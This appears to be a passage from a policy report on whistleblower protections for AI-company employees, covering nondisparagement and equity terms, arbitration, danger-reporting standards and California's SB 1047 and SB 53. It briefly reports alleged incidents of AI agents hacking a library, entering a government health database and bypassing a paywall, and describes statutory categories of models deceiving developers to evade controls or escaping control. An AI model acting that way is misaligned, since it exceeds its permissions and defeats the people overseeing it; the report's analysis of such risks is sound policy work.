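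Vested equity is much harder to take back. One employment lawyer told Vox that a threat to do so was "egregious and unusual". Basic contract law also helps the employee, because a company that offers only what she already owns gives her nothing in return for her promise to stay silent. OpenAI could have argued that its holding company's papers made vested units conditional on signing a general release, but such a release ordinarily gives up the right to sue, not the right to criticise. California courts also read forfeiture conditions strictly against the party that benefits from them.

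The company's best precedents come from Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court let a partnership withhold deferred payments from partners who had left and joined competitors, without reviewing whether the restriction was reasonable. Later that year, in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, it extended this approach to a corporation's stock awards. Both cases concerned competition, but a developer could argue that the same freedom of contract covers agreements not to criticize the company. Employees in California may be able to avoid Delaware law, because Section 925 of the state's Labor Code lets them reject a contract's choice of another state's law if they had no lawyer of their own when they signed.

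A departing employee's legal protection also depends on the form of her equity. California's Labor Code forbids an employer to demand a release before it pays wages it already owes, but this rule may not fully cover OpenAI's tactics. In *Shah v. Skillz* (2024), a California appeal court held that stock options were not wages under the Code. According to the National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026), OpenAI replaced its profit participation units, which carried a capped share of profits, and moved to restricted stock units in January 2026, while Anthropic uses both options and restricted stock units. Private companies often add a second condition to stock units, under which the employee receives shares only after the company is sold or listed on a stock market. Someone who thinks her units have vested may have met only the first condition.

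### Forced arbitration

Many employers require staff to agree in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) that employers may also require each employee to bring claims individually rather than as a group. California passed a law to stop employers from making these agreements a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2023 because it conflicted with the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925.

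Some whistleblower claims, including those under Sarbanes-Oxley, are exempt from mandatory arbitration. But two federal appeals courts have held that arbitration agreements can cover Dodd-Frank retaliation claims, the kind open to staff at private developers.

Arbitration does not stop anyone from reporting a danger, and it does not bind a government agency that brings its own case. It can be quicker and cheaper than a trial, and California requires the employer to pay most of the cost. Its main drawback here is secrecy. Arbitrators' decisions usually stay private and set no precedent, so a developer could win or lose several retaliation cases without any other employee learning how the law applies to AI. Sayidali and colleagues report that the current federal bills would bar advance agreements to arbitrate.

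### Anti-waiver clauses and outright bans

An anti-waiver clause in a statute provides that no contract can remove the rights the statute gives. Section 4712, the law for employees of federal contractors, and Grassley's bill both have one. Suppose an engineer who has signed a nondisclosure agreement sends a protected report to an inspector general. If the company sues her for breach, she can cite the clause, and the court must refuse to enforce the agreement against that report. If she sues for retaliation and the company produces a release she signed before the retaliation, the clause also prevents the release from blocking her claim.

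An anti-waiver clause covers only the disclosures that the statute protects. If the statute protects reports to Congress but not to journalists, a nondisclosure agreement still applies to what an employee tells a journalist. The clause also has no effect until somebody speaks. A company commits no offence by keeping the unenforceable wording in its contracts, where it can continue to deter staff.

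A ban makes it unlawful to have or offer the term, as Rule 21F-17 does for reports to the SEC. An agency can then inspect the contracts and impose a fine without waiting for a whistleblower to risk her career. Congress has regularly applied a version of this to federal contractors through annual spending acts, which bar agencies from funding contracts with companies whose confidentiality agreements stop staff from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. A third approach is to require the contract to state the exception, as California does, which at least tells employees about the right before they sign.

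A drafter has good reason to use all of these together, because the anti-waiver clause protects people who have already spoken and the ban helps those still deciding whether to speak. The burden on companies is modest if the ban covers only terms that restrict protected reports, because companies could keep all their other confidentiality terms.

### Why employers want these clauses

Companies have ordinary reasons for wanting departing employees to stay silent. Exit agreements keep secrets from rivals and attackers, and they also settle disputes. The company pays severance, the employee gives up the right to sue, and both sides avoid a public argument about why she left. Severance templates commonly include nondisparagement and secrecy terms, so a company may adopt them without intending to hide a danger. Some departing employees want a mutual nondisparagement clause because it stops the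 company from criticising them to their next employer.

These reasons are good for confidentiality clauses and weaker for nondisparagement clauses, which cover even facts that are already public. They are weakest for vested equity. An employee who accepts an extra six months' salary in return for discretion gets something new, but OpenAI was asking people to stay silent to keep equity they had already earned. None of the reasons requires a company to stop staff from making confidential reports to a government agency.

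### Exit terms in 2026

Most developers do not publish their exit agreements, so outsiders tend to learn the terms when someone defies them. OpenAI's public position has not changed since 2024, and one recent departure is consistent with it. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 and the next morning publicly advised his former colleagues to sell equity while they could, saying the leading AI companies were overvalued. He still held about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after a stock market listing. The old agreement imposed unlimited liability for financial harm, so the same remark would have been reckless under it.

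An Anthropic co-founder wrote in 2024 that the company had never tied nondisparagement terms to vested equity. It had, however, included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and it began removing them that June. The co-founder also wrote that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so. Coxon's resignation is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's terms have changed in practice, because he had no vested Anthropic equity that the company could threaten to take away.

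The most recent dispute is at Google DeepMind. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that two researchers who resigned over Google's military work drew attention in October 2026 to a clause in British contracts that forbids criticism of the company for life. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and the company has since dropped the lifetime term for new hires. Existing contracts still contain it. British law already voids such a clause where it would block a protected disclosure, but NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes an employee who thinks an unenforceable clause can only be there to intimidate people.

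### The engineer's $2 million

Suppose the San Francisco engineer sends her test results to a member of Congress and the company dismisses her. It gives her seven days to sign a lifelong nondisparagement agreement, or it will cancel her $2 million of vested equity. The equity is worth more than six years of her salary, and she already faces a visa deadline.

If she signs, she keeps the equity. If section 4712 covers her, its anti-waiver clause would let her keep talking to Congress despite the agreement, but she could not criticise the release in public. The exception that California requires in exit agreements would not help, because it protects disclosures of unlawful acts and she knows of none.

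If she refuses and the company cancels the equity, she can sue for breach of contract. Her case is strong if her grant papers contain no forfeiture condition. If they give the company discretion like that in OpenAI's, the result may depend on whether California or Delaware law applies, and an arbitrator may decide the case. Suppose her lawyer estimates a 70% chance of recovering the full amount. On average she would recover $1.4 million before legal fees, so refusing would cost her about $600,000 even though the law probably favours her.

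The company might instead leave her equity alone but exclude her from tender offers. She would still own $2 million on paper. If the company's value then fell by half, which Ho thought plausible for OpenAI, she would lose $1 million. She would struggle to prove that loss, since nobody could show when or at what price she would have sold.

The contractor has no equity to lose, but the staffing firm's nondisclosure agreement may frighten him just as much.

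Sayidali and colleagues propose listing equity clawbacks as retaliation, which would help the engineer only if her report counted as a protected disclosure. A statute based on the open letter's first demand would help her even if her report was not protected, because it would forbid companies to make a former employee's vested equity, or the chance to sell it, depend on silence about risks, whether or not the employee had ever reported anything.

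## Deciding what may be reported when no law is broken

Clauses that override silencing contracts usually cover only reports that a statute protects, so their value depends on which reports those are. Most whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking. That works in an industry with detailed safety rules, such as aircraft manufacturing.

AI testers often have no rule to cite when they report a danger, because legislators have written few rules about what a model may help its users do. Much of what constrains a developer is a safety framework it wrote itself. The danger is also usually uncertain, since a model may help cause a disaster if someone with that aim tries it, gets past the safeguards and succeeds. Testers may discover a new capability before any regulator knows it exists, so they can have something serious to report when no rule covers it.

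### Four ways to define a reportable danger

A drafter has four main options, and can combine them:

- Violations only, as in California's section 1102.5.
- A general danger standard. American statutes usually protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and UK law has a danger category of its own.
- A numerical threshold, such as the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's SB 53, which critics consider too high.
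- A list of named dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

With a list, everyone knows in advance what may be reported, but the list omits whatever its drafters did not think of. LawAI gives the example of a model that, with a little jailbreaking, provides expert guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. A list that mentions only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons would not protect a tester who reported this.

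### The federal standard

Congress adopted the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in a 1978 law for federal employees, which the Whistleblower Protection Act strengthened in 1989. Section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the U.S. Code forbids managers to punish an employee for disclosing information that she reasonably believes is evidence of a broken law, gross mismanagement, serious waste of public money, misuse of official power, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Any one of these is enough, so a danger can qualify even if nobody has broken a law. The section also protects disclosures to the press, unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs.

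According to a 1978 Senate report, an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency was not doing enough for the environment would have no protection, but a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who reported that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would be protected.

The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, which patrols federal parks and some roads around Washington. In 2003 the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for her force. She told a *Washington Post* reporter that she had too few officers and that the shortage put the public at risk. The Interior Department dismissed her in July 2004. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, ruled that she had only disagreed with a policy, and that such disagreement was protected only if no reasonable person could defend the policy.

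The appeals court rejected this approach in the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). The Board had used the test for gross mismanagement, but Congress had listed danger separately. The court gave three factors for judging a danger:

- The likelihood of harm. A disclosure should have no protection if harm could result only "under speculative or improbable conditions".
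- The timing. A harm likely in the near future counts for much more than one in the distant future.
- The nature of the harm, meaning its potential consequences.

Likelihood and timing affect how specific the danger is, and the consequences affect how substantial it is.

When the case returned, the Federal Circuit applied these factors to Chambers's interview in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). She had said that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court protected that statement because the harm was serious and had already happened, and she had identified its cause. It did not protect her remark that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, because the remark revealed no danger. In January 2011, six and a half years after her dismissal, the Board ordered the department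 to reinstate her.

Two older cases that the court cites come closer to AI testing. The Board protected a designer of body armour who warned that real mines were far more powerful than the threat the Army had asked him to design for. An employee of an agency that transports nuclear weapons won the right to a hearing after she objected to a plan to give safety management to people without the right training. Both employees compared a safeguard with the threat it had to withstand, much as a tester does when she shows that a user can defeat a model's safeguards. As the court describes them, neither complaint depended on a past injury.

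In 2008 the court repeated an earlier holding that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" does not qualify. This could count against an employee who reports a model before its release, when all the harm from it lies in the future. Under the 2010 opinion, however, harm that is likely in the reasonably foreseeable future does qualify. These rulings concern federal employees, but a court reading the same phrase in an AI statute would probably start with them.

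### New York Labor Law 740

New York applies the phrase "substantial and specific danger" to private employers. Until 25 January 2022, section 740 protected a report to a supervisor or public body only if the employer had actually broken a law and the violation created such a danger, with an exception for health care fraud (McKinney's Consolidated Laws of New York, *Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition*, 2021). Under the current text, employees need only reasonably believe that there is a violation or a danger (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*).

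Courts disagree about whether the new wording covers events before it took effect. *A Look Back on the Retroactivity of New York’s Amended Whistleblower Protection* (Trafimow and Nemon, 2025) describes two of their decisions. In *Spiegel v. 226 Realty* (2024), a state appeals court applied the new wording and revived a claim that had failed only because the employee could not prove an actual violation. In *Accettola v. He* (2025), a federal judge applied the old wording to an employee who had made disclosures about her employer's pandemic relief loans, and she lost because the loans had nothing to do with public health or safety. The dispute affects only old cases, so an AI worker who suffers retaliation now can rely on the new wording.

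New York courts have accepted at least one danger that was probable rather than certain. In *Lawlor v. Wymbs* (2023), the employee alleged that the employer had allowed people to gather indoors without masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic, before vaccines. The court held that this was "hardly 'mere speculation'" and let the claim go ahead. Nobody could have predicted who would infect whom, so the case helps an AI tester who cannot identify a victim. It helps less with catastrophic misuse of a model, which would be rarer than infection was at the time.

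The other terms of section 740 are a mixture of strong and weak:

- It covers employees, former employees and self-employed contractors.
- It protects reports to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes any government agency and any member of Congress. It doesn't protect reports to the press.
- Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act.
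- It contains no clause that overrides nondisclosure agreements.
- She has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. She can win back her job, lost pay and legal fees, plus punitive damages if the violation was wilful, malicious or wanton. Threatening to report a worker to the immigration authorities counts as retaliation.

### A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths

In a hypothetical example, an engineer believes that releasing a model carries a 1% chance, over the next year, of an attack that kills 10,000 people. She gets this figure by multiplying a 10% chance that a capable group tries, a 50% chance that it gets past the safeguards, and a 20% chance that its attack then works. Her colleague thinks a medical chatbot built on the same model is 90% likely to give advice that kills 20 people over the year, in separate incidents.

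Suppose an AI developer plans two releases, neither of which breaks a law. One has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that kills 10,000 people, and the other is a chatbot with a 90% chance of causing 20 deaths. The expected number of deaths is 100 for the first release and 18 for the second. By that measure the first is more than five times as serious, although the attack will probably never happen.

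| Drafting choice | 1% chance of 10,000 deaths | 90% chance of 20 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Violations only | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Substantial and specific danger | Doubtful: very grave, but a court might call it improbable | Reportable: serious, likely and soon |
| More than 50 deaths from one incident | Reportable if a 1% risk is large enough to count | Not reportable, however likely |
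| Named dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control) | Reportable if the attack uses a listed method | Not reportable |

The general standard may therefore exclude the danger with the higher expected toll, while the numerical threshold excludes the one that will almost certainly kill someone. A drafter could improve the general standard by telling courts to weigh likelihood and severity together, so that a very large harm could qualify even if it is unlikely. American negligence law offers a model in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), where Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause.

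Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests another approach as part of a plan for a government-run project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The paper proposes widening the danger standard for federal contractors' staff to include a reasonable belief that the disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. If a report would halve the 1% risk, it would save 50 lives on average, so the engineer would qualify. But the engineer's protection would depend partly on whether the authority could act on her report, which she can't easily know.

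The engineer can also help herself by describing the danger in terms of what she found. Her tests provide good evidence about the 50% figure but very little about the other two. If she reports that users can defeat the safeguards, how they do it, and what the model then provided, an agency with access to intelligence can estimate the rest.

### The case for a broad standard

Supporters of the general standard argue that nobody can list the dangers of a technology that keeps changing, and that the people who find a danger rarely know how large it is. Under a numerical threshold, a tester must estimate casualties before she can safely speak. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have never required a catastrophe under the federal standard. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) value the standard's wording because courts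 have interpreted it for three decades, but object that the main Senate bill complicates it by adding a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. LawAI would extend the standard to national security.

Advocates of stronger protection praise case law that settles less than they suggest. It comes from government workplaces and discounts improbable harms, which makes it an awkward fit for the AI risks that worry them most.

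### The case for a narrow standard

Critics of a broad standard can point out that every release involves a judgement about risk, and a competent person on the safety team will often want to wait. If her objection counts as a protected disclosure and the company later passes her over for promotion, she could sue. Under the contributing factor standard, the company might then bear most of the burden of proof.

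The *Chambers* rulings answer part of this objection. Under them, a warning about danger stays protected even when it comes with a policy disagreement, but the disagreement alone is not protected. In 2012 Congress added a similar rule to the statute for federal employees, excluding communications about lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes that they show a violation, a danger or another listed wrong. At an AI developer, "we should wait another month" would be an opinion about policy, while "seven of our ten attempts got past the safeguards" would be evidence of a danger. A company might fairly reply that the *Chambers* litigation took more than six years to separate two remarks in one newspaper interview, and that managers need to know sooner which remarks are protected.

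The second worry is vagueness. A numerical threshold or a list gives a company clearer notice of which reports it must not punish. But vagueness does much less harm here than in a safety regulation, because a whistleblower law doesn't restrict which models a developer may release. A cautious company can comply by not punishing anyone for raising a safety concern. Vagueness is a bigger problem if the law also protects refusal to work, as New York's does. A developer with few qualified testers might have to delay a launch because one of them refused to take part.

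One objection to a low threshold is that officials could receive so many weak reports that they miss the serious ones. Suppose frontier developers employ 10,000 people, and one in 20 sends a report each year. If a first reading takes four hours, the 500 reports would take 2,000 hours, or roughly one official's working year. Serious reports would need far more time, but the first reading is manageable. A high threshold could also keep some concerns from ever reaching an official, because a worker who isn't sure that hers qualifies may stay silent.

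On balance, the broad standard is better for confidential reports to an authority. A narrower one is easier to justify for reports to the press, because nobody can screen out a mistaken warning or protect a secret before publication.

### How reasonable belief limits abuse

Under the federal statute, an employee's belief is reasonable if a "disinterested observer" who knew the essential facts that she knew or could readily have found out could reach the same conclusion. A tester who reports one alarming result and ignores 200 reassuring ones in the same shared folder would therefore struggle to win protection. But the observer only has to be able to agree with her, so she does not lose merely because her manager reasonably disagreed.

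An employee's expertise can help her case. The Federal Circuit gave weight to Chambers's knowledge of public safety and to her supervisor's admission that police staffing could affect traffic safety. The statute protects a disclosure whatever the employee's reason for making it, so an engineer with a grudge is protected if she has good evidence. A sincere belief without evidence is not enough. Illinois, by contrast, requires a good-faith belief. As a deterrent, New York lets a court order an employee to pay the employer's legal fees if her lawsuit had no basis in law or fact.

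### The engineer's warning under each choice

Under a violations-only law, the San Francisco engineer has no protection, because she can name no law that the release would break.

Her claim has a good chance under the general danger standard. The potential harm is grave, the release is close, and she can show how a user gets around the safeguards. Her claim is weaker because she ran only a few tests and the likelihood of an attempted attack is unknown. If there is time, she could strengthen it by repeating the tests before she reports. Her manager's disagreement would not defeat her claim.

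Under a numerical threshold, the employee has to guess whether her report qualifies. If the model gave serious help towards mass harm, more than 50 deaths seem possible, but she cannot say how many people it might hurt, and a company lawyer would ask how she arrived at any number she gave. Under a list of named dangers, the answer depends on the kind of help the model gave. Instructions for a biological weapon would probably qualify, but instructions for a conventional bomb might not.

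If she worked in New York, section 740 would probably protect a report to a federal agency or a member of Congress. She could go directly to either one, since her manager has seen the results and does not intend to act on them. Her nondisclosure agreement would still be a problem, and she would have no protection if she went to a journalist.

The contractor has the same evidence but faces another difficulty. Section 740 protects reports about an activity "of the employer", and the developer, not his staffing firm, is releasing the model. He would have to persuade a court that the developer was also his employer because it directed his work.

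## State AI laws: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York and Illinois

California's legislature has twice passed whistleblower protections for AI workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first set, in SB 1047, in September 2024. He signed the second, in SB 53, a year later, after late amendments had removed coverage for contractors. New York enacted its own frontier AI law in December 2025 but did not add whistleblower protections to it, so workers there rely on the state's general whistleblower statute.

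### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. Employees could have reported breaches of the bill's safety duties to the state attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. They could also have reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law", and even if the model was too small to come under the rest of the bill.

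"Employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing the risk. The ban on retaliation also applied to the developer's contractors, so a staffing firm could not have dismissed a tester for making a report. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, open it to their contractors' staff, and keep records of the reports for seven years.

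Newsom vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to these terms. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length, he objected that the bill regulated only the most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

### How contractors lost their protection

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, tried again in 2025 with SB 53. An early version consisted of whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, according to California's Senate Judiciary Committee. Wiener added requirements to publish safety information after Newsom's expert group reported in June. At that stage the bill still protected both employees and contractors of large developers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

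An Assembly committee released the bill on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it, and by 5 September legislators had rewritten dozens of lines, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The new text no longer covered contractors, and it protected employees who reported dangers only if they worked on the risk of serious incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had lost their protection as a result.

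Nobody has fully explained who asked for this limit on who qualifies. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the talks. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. The clearest explanation comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. He told the Public Press that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protection unfairly, and that the sponsors took the companies' worries about trade secrets and public disputes seriously.

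| Question | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers working on risk | Employees working on the risk of serious incidents; other employees only for reports of violations |
| What may they report? | A breach of the bill's safety duties, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A breach of SB 53, or a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
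| To whom? | Attorney general or Labor Commissioner | Attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
| Despite which contracts? | Any term of employment that prevents a protected report | Any rule, policy or contract that prevents a protected report |
| With what remedy? | Court orders, a $10,000 penalty, and a suit by the attorney general | Court orders, legal fees and a burden of proof that favours the worker |

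SB 53 kept SB 1047's most important idea, that workers can report a danger even when no law has been broken. It also added protection for telling a supervisor and wrote the standard of proof into the statute. Gandhi's worry about trade secrets is a better argument against protecting disclosures to the press, which neither bill did, than against protecting contractors who write to the attorney general.

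### Covered employees and everyone else

SB 53's whistleblower provisions are sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

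- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this causes death, injury or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

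A covered employee may report a danger that breaks no law, while other employees may report only violations, under section 1102.5. SB 53 gives those other employees more violations to report. A large frontier developer must now follow its own published safety framework, so skipping a test that the framework promises is unlawful. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though the Act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this wider range of reportable violations as the law's major success.

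The boundary between the two groups is unclear. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety and might even cover everyone with some responsibility for information security, since the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. But a court could limit it to the few people who assess catastrophic risks. An engineer who builds the system that filters dangerous requests may not know which group she belongs to until a court rules.

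### Catastrophic risk

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". The second phrase does most of the narrowing. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the company's work on the model must contribute materially to harm above SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. All of the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

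- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion. The San Francisco Public Press treats this rule as a limit on what a whistleblower can recover in a lawsuit, but section 1107.2 only affects what counts as property damage.

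As LawAI points out, the statute leaves out cyberattacks that a human directs, however large they are. Suppose a covered employee foresaw an attack that would shut down hospitals and kill 200 people. She would be protected for warning the attorney general if an AI agent would plan and carry out the attack unsupervised, but not if a criminal would direct the model through every step.

Three recent alleged incidents fall far short of the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit that four nonprofits brought against AI companies in November 2026, alleges that AI agents tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. If the allegations are true, these are failures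 of control that insiders might see coming. But an employee who had warned of one beforehand would have had to argue that the same weakness could lead to something far worse.

Under SB 53, an employee of a frontier developer can also report a danger from one of its smaller models, because the Labor Code definition refers to a "foundation model", a general-purpose model of any size.

### Recipients and contracts

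SB 53 protects reports made to the attorney general, a "federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, but an employee could still report a violation to that office under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

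Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that the statute does not specify whether it means the state or the US attorney general. This should rarely matter, because the statute also protects disclosures to federal authorities, and the US attorney general is one. A more serious problem is that neither Luskin nor LawAI is sure that "federal authority" includes members of Congress, so a careful employee would write to a federal agency instead. The statute does not protect disclosures to the press, even in an emergency.

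SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. This applies to existing nondisclosure agreements as well as new ones. The law separately forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures protected by section 1102.5. Unlike that section, SB 53 has no exception for trade secrets, which helps a tester whose evidence consists of unpublished results.

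The company must also tell employees about these rights. It can either post a permanent notice at work and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and obtain an acknowledgement.

Reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law. LawAI and Luskin criticise the lack of explicit confidentiality for whistleblowers who go to the authorities. The criticism is largely right, but SB 53 lets covered employees use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

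The attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. LawAI doubts that reporting a danger would achieve much if no one has broken a law, because the attorney general would have no clear mandate to intervene.

### The internal channel

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to provide a "reasonable" process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees need only believe in good faith that the information shows a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report.

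The quarterly briefings could inform a board of a dispute that managers would rather settle quietly. But the board might not learn of a report made just after one briefing until the next, almost three months later, and a company can release a model in that time. The statute sets no faster route for urgent reports.

Anonymity may also be weak in practice. If only 15 people had access to a set of test results, a manager could often work out who had written about them. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly bar the company from trying to find out. It also notes that an employee can use the channel in good faith, but if the company identifies and dismisses her, she must show reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim under section 1107.1. Someone who honestly misread a single test could meet the first standard and fail the second.

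### Proof, court orders and penalties

An employee who sues under section 1107.1 has the same standard of proof as under section 1102.5, so she need only show that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order before the case is decided. The California Legislature set a low threshold, requiring her to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order, but the order cannot stop the company from disciplining her for something unrelated.

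The financial penalties for retaliation are much weaker. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that publishes a false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework, but not for retaliation. LawAI takes the penalty for retaliation to be the $10,000 in section 1102.5. A company could face up to $1 million for a false safety statement and only $10,000 for dismissing the employee who reported it. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 in under 11 minutes. Even this penalty may not apply if the employee reported a lawful danger, because section 1102.5 covers violations.

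Damages could cost a company much more than the penalty, but the statute does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages. Luskin expects litigation over what an employee who wins can recover, and notes that the statute sets no time limit for suing and does not block forced arbitration. LawAI, by contrast, assumes that damages are available. A dismissed employee might also sue for dismissal against public policy, citing section 1107.1 as the policy.

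### Which companies it covers, and the first cases

SB 53 creates no register of frontier developers. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. The true number was probably higher, since companies often keep their computing totals private. Fine-tuning also counts toward the threshold, and a company qualifies as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past it. In its letter supporting the bill, reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic described the bill as governing "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". xAI is now probably a large frontier developer too, because it has since become part of SpaceX and the revenue test includes affiliates.

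The plaintiffs in the November complaint call Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX "Frontier AI Companies", but this is not a finding under SB 53. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer. It has no such duty for the definition of "covered employee".

No retaliation suit under section 1107.1 appears to have become public by mid-November 2026, although a case in arbitration or a confidential settlement would be hard to detect. The attorney general's first annual summary of whistleblower reports is due from 1 January 2027. It will contain only anonymised totals, but these may show whether anyone is using the law.

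The closest public case began before the law took effect. *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* (Berg, 2026) reported on 9 June that a former engineer had sued xAI in a California state court. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, the engineer, Devin Kim, led work on the tools used to refine the company's chatbot, Grok, after its initial training. He alleges that he warned executives that releasing Grok without proper safeguards could help spread weapons of mass destruction, and that a co-founder dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his safety findings. No court has ruled on his claims.

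SB 53 was not yet in force when Kim lost his job, so he cannot use it, but his case shows where disputes under it are likely to arise. His warning about weapons fits the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but his complaints about discrimination do not. The company could argue that someone who builds research tools is not responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, and Kim could reply that he had also re-evaluated the chatbot for bias and proposed safeguards. He also alleges that the co-founder misrepresented figures to avoid an audit under EU rules. Section 1102.5 would not cover that allegation by itself, because it protects reports of breaches of American law.

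### The argument over scope

The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that it protects fewer people in narrower circumstances. Other whistleblower laws, including the federal statute of 1978, had for decades protected reports of practices that break no law, a protection Wiener had called "a very bold new step" in SB 53. The newspaper also reported that many well-known AI whistleblowers would not have qualified for protection, because of their jobs or because they spoke before any harm occurred.

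The point about job titles is strong, but the law does protect covered employees who report before harm occurs. The newspaper's comparison table lists them as "not protected", apparently because three of the four critical safety incidents involve actual harm. Those incidents determine which employees are covered, and an employee can be responsible for the *risk* of an incident that has never happened. Section 1107.1 then protects her reports of a foreseeable danger. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, although one critic told the newspaper that she must prove a catastrophe would happen.

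Even with that correction, the numerical threshold is hard to defend. LawAI calls it unprecedented and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. SB 1047 also had a high threshold, but it did not limit danger reports to harm from a single incident, and it protected many more of the people likely to notice a danger.

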